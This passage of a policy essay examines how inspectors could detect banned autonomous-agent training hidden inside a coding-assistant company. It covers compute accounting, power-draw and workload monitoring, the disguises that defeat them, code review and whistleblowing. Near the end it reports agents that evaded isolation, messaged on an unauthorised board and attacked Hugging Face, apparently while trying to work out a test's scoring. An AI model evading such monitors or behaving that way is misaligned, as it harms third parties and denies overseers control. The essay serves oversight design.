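The dispute would resemble those under Article I of the BWC. An inspector could ask how much non-software training a coding product needs, as UNMOVIC asked how much feed Iraq needed. But nobody has a reliable figure, and a company could reasonably say that better general skills improve its product. Even the company's own engineers might not know which purpose a given training environment served.

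#### Measured capability

Under this kind of rule, a system would be illegal if it passed certain tests, such as completing month-long tasks in several unrelated fields. The developer's reasons would not matter, just as they do not matter under nuclear safeguards. If the coding product passed the tests, the company could not excuse it by pointing to its customers.

The product could still divert attention from another model. AI companies normally have unreleased models in development, so finding one would not surprise inspectors. They would need to test it to tell whether it was the next version of the product or a banned system. Test results depend on the harness, because a model can do more with good tools and a long memory than without them.

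Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate capability, but they chose computing limits because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Under a capability rule, regulators could therefore detect a violation only after the illegal model exists, which may be too late if the rule is meant to prevent its development.

#### Computing power

Computing is easier to count. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide cap on the computing used to train a model, and Aguirre and the MIRI group later included one in their own proposals. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than any developer had used when he wrote, so it would not have affected existing coding products. The MIRI treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.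 Under that treaty, a company could keep selling an old coding agent but could not train a much larger successor.

The treaty would also allow further training of existing models, up to 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an official list. So a coding company could keep making modest improvements to its product, and inspectors would have to check that each one was modest.

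A lawful product could make a run above the cap harder to notice among the company's other computing, but it would not excuse the run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days. If a company runs 10,000 chips for its customers, inspectors would have to notice that a tenth of them had been used for something else for less than two weeks. This discrepancy is smaller than the missing growth medium in Iraq, though computer records can be much better than Iraq's were.

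Efficiency gains would weaken the cap over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is why the treaty also restricts research. But Scher and colleagues also cite a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and a coding company would have far more chips than that for its ordinary work. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a serious project would eventually need larger tests, which are easier to see.

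A company might also build a more autonomous agent without much training, by improving the harness around an existing model. The MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and other methods that do not alter the model, but its commentary lists advances in the algorithms for running models among the research to restrict. Work on a better harness could therefore be permitted or restricted, depending on how the treaty's technical body read the text. Daley argues more broadly that a training cap cannot permanently substitute for a limit on capability, because a model can gain new abilities from extra computing while it runs, without further training.

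Aguirre's cap on how fast a system can run covers part of this gap. He estimates that the cap, 10^20 FLOP per second, equals roughly 100,000 H100s. It applies to a system of connected models and software, so regulators would have to decide whether 30,000 agents in one company form a single system or 30,000 small ones.

### Would the cover hold?

One reason to take the comparison seriously is that a successful coding company has real customers and an income that explains its budget. Inspectors doubted Al Hakam because its business made no commercial sense, and the money behind South Africa's laboratories could be traced to the army. If inspectors compared a coding company's buildings, staff and computers with its stated purpose, they would find that everything matched.

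Biopreparat hid weapons work in the drug industry, which few people abroad had reason to suspect. But under a ban on autonomous agents, companies that sell coding agents would be among the first places inspectors visited, and Scher expects such organisations to declare themselves and accept monitoring. The overlap between coding assistants and autonomous agents might also persuade lawmakers to regulate the coding product. Inspections can still fail, though. UN inspectors repeatedly visited Iraq's Al Dawrah vaccine plant and judged it legitimate.

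A second objection is that customers test a coding agent every day. They would quickly expose a sham product, which makes a fake business very hard to maintain, and they might notice if a new version suddenly became much better at unrelated work. But a real business could still serve as cover, because customers see only the model they are allowed to use. A buyer of Biopreparat's medicines could have confirmed that they worked without learning anything about the weapons research at Obolensk.

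Employees are a greater risk to a hidden project. AI researchers change jobs and take with them some idea of what their old employer was doing. The field is small enough that former colleagues would probably wonder why a group of good researchers had stopped publishing or talking about their work. Criminal penalties would make people more reluctant to join. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

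Still, most of the staff might have nothing to reveal. An engineer who builds an accounting task for a coding agent could believe it is for the product, just as the pesticide workers at Omutninsk believed in their product. If AI agents did most of the research, a project might also need only a few people who understood its purpose. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but also that monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so automation could help inspectors too.

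Secret work on agents is probably unattractive to most companies, because a company profits from an ability by selling it. Soviet officers had no wish to advertise their weapons, but a company with the best general agent in the world would normally want everyone to know. If it kept the agent secret, it would bear the costs and legal risk without any sales. But the agent could still earn money indirectly, by improving the lawful product or speeding up the company's research. A government could also pay for it, as South Africa's did for its laboratories. Aguirre argues that states already see advanced AI as a possible military revolution and fear that a rival will develop it first.

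The most important difference from the biological cases may be quantity. Al Hakam's bulk production left a gap in Iraq's accounts. An AI developer needs to train a model only once and can then copy it at almost no cost. After that, inspectors might find the cluster only serving customers. Daley warns that a system that detects a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Inspectors at a coding company would therefore need evidence of the training while it was under way.

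## What inspectors could check at a coding-assistant company

Inspectors would need to catch banned training while it was under way, so the most useful checks would run continuously. Researchers have designed most of these checks for treaties between rival states, but inspectors could also apply many of them to a single company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups them into six layers: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but a determined operator could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

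Baker and colleagues analyse only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but research projects can be much smaller. Scher considers research harder to detect than past weapons programmes because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them. A coding company is easier to inspect than a secret laboratory because inspectors know where it is and can monitor the computers it declares, but a small project would be hard to notice among the company's other work.

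### Accounting for the computers

Inspectors could start with the total amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders check it, and the operator then has to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation. UNSCOM applied the same reasoning to kilograms of growth medium at Al Hakam.

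A hypothetical company shows how precise the accounts would have to be. Its 100,000 accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, provide 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month.

| Use | Accelerator-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Customer service, estimated | 60, with an error of 3 either way |
| Declared research | 9 |
| Unexplained | 3 |
| Total | 72 |

The 3 million unexplained hours are within the 5 per cent error in the estimate for customer service, so inspectors would have no grounds for an accusation. But if each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, those hours amount to about 4.3 × 10^24 operations (3 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14). That is about a fifth of what the research institute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and more than four times the MIRI draft treaty's limit for a new training run.

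To notice smaller amounts, inspectors would need a much better estimate of customer service.

| Hidden computing in a month (operations) | Accelerator-hours | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 × 10^24 | 3 million | 5% |
| 10^24, the draft treaty's limit for new training runs | 694,000 | 1.2% |
| 10^23, its limit for further training of an existing model | 69,000 | 0.12% |
| 10^21, enough for many research experiments | 694 | 0.001% |

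The third row matters for autonomous agents because later-stage training starts from a model that can already read, write and program. Adding or strengthening certain skills may take far less computing than building the model did, though developers sometimes use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning. Scher estimates that experiments needing fewer than eight H100s use around 10^21 operations, the figure in the last row. No realistic balance would reveal an experiment of that size.

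Keeping accounts for longer would help only with some kinds of error. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, so the total error over a year would grow only to about 10 million hours. A constant gap of 3 million hours a month would reach 36 million and stand out. But if inspectors consistently misjudged how much computing a customer request takes, the same error would recur every month. A training run might also finish within a few weeks.

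Inspectors could check the figure for customer service against the customers' own copies of their bills. UNSCOM had no check this good at Al Hakam, because the plant's main pesticide buyer was also its owner. Agents that work only inside the company leave no such outside records, so inspectors would have to rely on the company's description of the 9 million research hours. Those hours could hide three times as much computing as the gap could, and the accounts could still balance if the declared research were itself the banned work.

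Inspectors could test the descriptions by repeating a sample of the declared work and checking whether the results match. Both sides would need to trust the data centre that did this, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." At a coding company, the sample would also contain customers' programs, so the company and its customers would have good reasons to resist even if the company had nothing to hide.

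#### What a power meter adds

Every operation uses energy, so inspectors might use a power meter to check how much computing a machine does. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements of Nvidia A100 chips that even a perfect meter could miss hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work might use a faster type of arithmetic than the declared work.

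This upper limit assumes that several worst cases occur together, but a work schedule constructed in the paper would still hide at least 41 per cent of capacity. The energy used by a single operation varied about 25-fold in the paper's tests, depending mainly on the number format, and a meter outside the chip cannot detect which format the chip is using.

With the strictest additional checks, including repeating the declared work under observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent of capacity. For the invented company, that is about 4.2 million accelerator-hours at full speed, more than the 3 million already missing. An error of 5 per cent is therefore close to the best Kimpson and colleagues achieved with power measurements, while 1.2 per cent is much smaller than they achieved.

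A meter would be more useful for checking claims that chips were idle. The invented balance leaves out idle and broken chips, but a real company would have some and could use them to explain a gap. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power supply, a facility's power draw falls towards 20 to 25 per cent of full power when its accelerators stop working. If a company said a building had been idle but the meter showed nearly full power, inspectors could ask about the contradiction.

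#### Separating the chips that serve customers

Scher and Thiergart also find it especially promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers, but not the data that chips need to exchange in a large training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

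A company that also trains models could accept such limits on only the chips that serve customers. This would make the accounts much easier to check. If the limited chips provided 60 million of the 72 million hours, inspectors could concentrate on the other 12 million, of which research explains 9 million. The missing 3 million would be a quarter of those 12 million, and the company could no longer blame an error in the figures for customer use. But the limited chips could still run smaller jobs, and better methods of training across slow connections would weaken the restriction.

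### Telling training from customer service

Inspectors could also try to infer what kind of work the chips are doing, which is called workload classification. In a large training run, thousands of chips run in sync near full power for days or months. During inference, when a finished model responds to customers' requests, power use varies with those requests. Four studies from 2026 measured how well a program can distinguish training from inference.

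*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving their detection program in response. The readings do not expose the model or its data, which should make them easier for companies to accept. But the operator controls the software that reports them, so the results hold only if the hardware prevents tampering.

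An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. Their main accuracy figure comes from testing their identification program on models that were new to it. They also made 680 recordings of disguised training and found that the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

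Probes on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham also studied using a single power meter for a whole facility. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), they looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, that training produces. Only one of the eight disguises they tried defeated the method. In small-scale tests, that disguise increased the computing needed to train a model equally well by 93 to 267 per cent.

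Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different method that needs no examples of banned work. He recorded a chip's current while it did the permitted work, and a program then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from that recording.

| Study | What it measured | Main result | Disguised or hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine kinds of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises |
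| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | With the best disguise, as little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second readings of training detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

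These are good results for a young field, but the conditions were easier than those an inspector would face. Two of the studies used a single chip, and Kimpson's AI model was tiny by commercial standards. The facility study had no measurements from a real data centre. Its method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

Kimpson's method also depends on the first recordings. When he left some of the permitted work out of them, the monitor usually raised constant false alarms, so he could at least tell that something was wrong. But in one version it missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm during the permitted work. Recordings that included some training could have the same effect. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely. They could also run known training from time to time to test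 the alarm, although Kimpson found that this would not expose every fault.

False alarms would be a serious problem at a large company. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate were typical, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Nearly all alarms would then be false, just as nearly all the flagged plants were innocent in the earlier example of 1,000 dual-use factories. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips over longer periods and investigate only persistent patterns.

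Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would give inspectors only part of what they need at a coding company, which has lawful reasons to do both. Scher makes a similar point about research bans, most of which would not simply separate training from inference. Inspectors could use the classifier to detect an undeclared training run, or to find that chips reserved for customers were being used for something else, but not to tell whether a declared run taught the model programming or planning.

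### Records of training and purchases

To find out what a training run was for, inspectors would need its records, ideally listing the code, data and chips used, the starting model and the resulting model. They could compare the dates and chips with the register of computing, then repeat part of the run to see whether the result was similar. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fabricate results that pass such a test, so inspectors would need further checks on the data and code.

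Scher proposes that companies register research plans in advance. Companies cannot predict where research will lead, but registering a plan makes violations harder to excuse. A company that left work out of its plan would have broken a clear rule, whatever the work was for. If the company had described the work truthfully and the authority approved it by mistake, the authority would share the blame.

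No team of inspectors could read all the code at a large software company. Scher suggests that an AI system screen it and report only possible violations, which would also protect trade secrets. He ranks automated code review among the best methods for monitoring declared organisations. Developers already use similar tools to find bugs. It would be harder to prove that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had manipulated the reviewing system.

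The same approach could cover AI agents' work. Scher proposes using classifiers to scan requests and answers for banned research. AI companies already screen requests for other prohibited uses, so adding a category would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the screening covers every model and chip would be harder. At a coding-assistant company, much of the screened material would also be customers' private code, and many lawful requests would concern AI because some customers are AI developers.

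#### Training environments

Purchases of training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, would provide more direct evidence of a company's purpose. An order for 10,000 programming exercises would fit a coding business, but the company would need to explain a large order for simulated negotiations or company management. Inspectors could check the company's records against the supplier's copy of the contract, as UNSCOM did when a supplier's information contradicted Iraq's account of its air filters.

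This check is only an idea so far. Scher's list of 28 mechanisms has no separate entry for it, although he proposes that inspectors review training data and that intelligence agencies look for signs of chip rental and hiring. There seems to be no published test of how well inspectors could judge a company's purpose from the environments it buys. Inspectors would also find no invoice for environments that a company writes itself or has its agents write.

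Many purchases would be as ambiguous as the accounting task described earlier, so inspectors would learn more from the overall mix of purchases than from any one order. For example, they could ask what share of training time went to tasks outside software, and whether that share had risen without a new product to explain it.

### Testing the models

If a rule limited what models can do, inspectors would have to test them. Tests could also help inspectors check compliance with a limit on training or research. Scher proposes looking for improvements that the declared work cannot explain. Suppose a company says it has trained its model only on software, but a new version is much better than the last at managing a simulated business for a month. The company would then have to explain the result, as Iran had to explain the uranium particles found at Kalaye.

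Tests of a model's abilities are weaker evidence than isotope measurements of uranium. The physics of enrichment is well understood, so an isotope measurement rules out many innocent explanations. Nobody can predict a model's abilities that reliably, and a model might become better at planning because it was trained on larger programming tasks. Scher therefore treats test results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

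Testing the released product is easy, since inspectors can buy it like anyone else. Internal models are more important and much harder to test. Inspectors would first have to know that a model exists, then confirm that the company has given them the right one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test on chips with a protected area that admits only code both sides have approved. This way, the company would not have to hand over its model, and the inspectors could keep their questions secret. Current chips may not be secure enough to withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

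A model can also pass a test because the testers failed to bring out its full abilities. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives or set a firm upper bound on its most dangerous abilities. It adds that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to fill the gap. Tests are therefore better at showing that a company has exceeded a limit than that it has stayed within it.

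### Employees and resident evaluators

Inspectors would need no new technology to interview staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview people at a facility. At a coding company, they could ask engineers separately what a project was for, who requested it and which tests decided whether it had succeeded. Engineers who invent their answers will find it hard to agree on these details. But engineers who believe in the product will give consistent answers even if their managers have another purpose.

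Scher suggests research into better lie detection but acknowledges that scientists have not shown the polygraph to be a reliable screening tool. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the technology. Their caution seems justified here, since even a perfect lie detector would not help with an employee who had never learned the truth.

Whistleblowers can reveal things inspectors would not know to ask about. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes anonymous channels and, for people in other countries, asylum that covers their families.

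Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared to inspectors. An engineer may not know why she is training a model to negotiate, but if the declaration says the company trains only on software, she will know it is false. This would not have helped the pesticide workers at Omutninsk, who had no contact with the weapons work, but it might have helped scientists who had been told only about their own part of a project, if they could have reported safely.

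Whistleblowing would become less reliable as automation reduced the number of people who understood a project. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 64 per cent with 50 people (1 − 0.98^50), but under 10 per cent with 5.

Evaluators who work at the company full time could use all these sources together. The American nuclear regulator has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher takes this as a model for AI companies. Resident inspectors learn what normal work looks like and can attend meetings, follow up odd remarks and ask to see a file the same day. By contrast, inspectors visited Al Hakam only once in 1992 and once in 1993.

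A resident inspector at a power station can walk around the reactor, but evaluators at an AI company depend on accounts and permissions that the company controls. They would need to know about every computing cluster, including rented ones, and be able to search internal messages and code. Without such access, they might see only a well-run product team. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to trust their hosts too much, so an inspectorate would probably want to rotate them.

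### What access exists now

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, request access to source code, and impose fines. But the Act's definition of these models excludes those a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission might therefore have no power to inspect an agent used only inside the laboratory.

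California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who report such risks. It would give an inspector documents and perhaps witnesses, but no right to inspect the company itself. *Position* points out that legislators left out the third-party safety determination in an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

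Illinois has a law on audits, but auditors check whether a company meets its legal duties, and no state yet forbids autonomous general agents. An audit could still produce reliable records that inspectors might use if the law changed.

None of these laws gives inspectors as much power as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. It may still deter some violations, but it has not been tested against a government determined to obstruct an inspection.

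Companies have also promised access voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to doing this and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. How much the evaluators could learn would depend on whether they could see internal models, choose their own questions and publish criticism. A company can also withdraw its invitation, perhaps when access matters most.

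So far, outside checks have been narrower. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used protected chips for confidential safety tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Both cases show that companies can let outsiders examine sensitive systems, but neither involved a search for banned work at a company that wanted to hide it.

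### Evidence from outside the company

The incident that METR investigated began with an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, as it later described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills at the time.

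METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored.

No law banned this project, and OpenAI published its own report, but outsiders learned of the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its agents. A company's records and staff may therefore be an incomplete source even when the company is hiding nothing. Inspectors would also want reports from website operators, cloud providers and security firms, which have their own records of what agents do on their systems.

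Reports from outside victims would reveal only some kinds of activity. Agents that stay inside a company's network leave no such victims, and a company could describe an escaped agent as a product test that went wrong. The Sverdlovsk outbreak likewise gave foreign governments a reason for suspicion but did not lead them to Biopreparat. An outside victim can at least provide dates, network addresses and copies of the agents' traffic. Inspectors could then ask the company which model was running then, on which chips, and what purpose its register listed.
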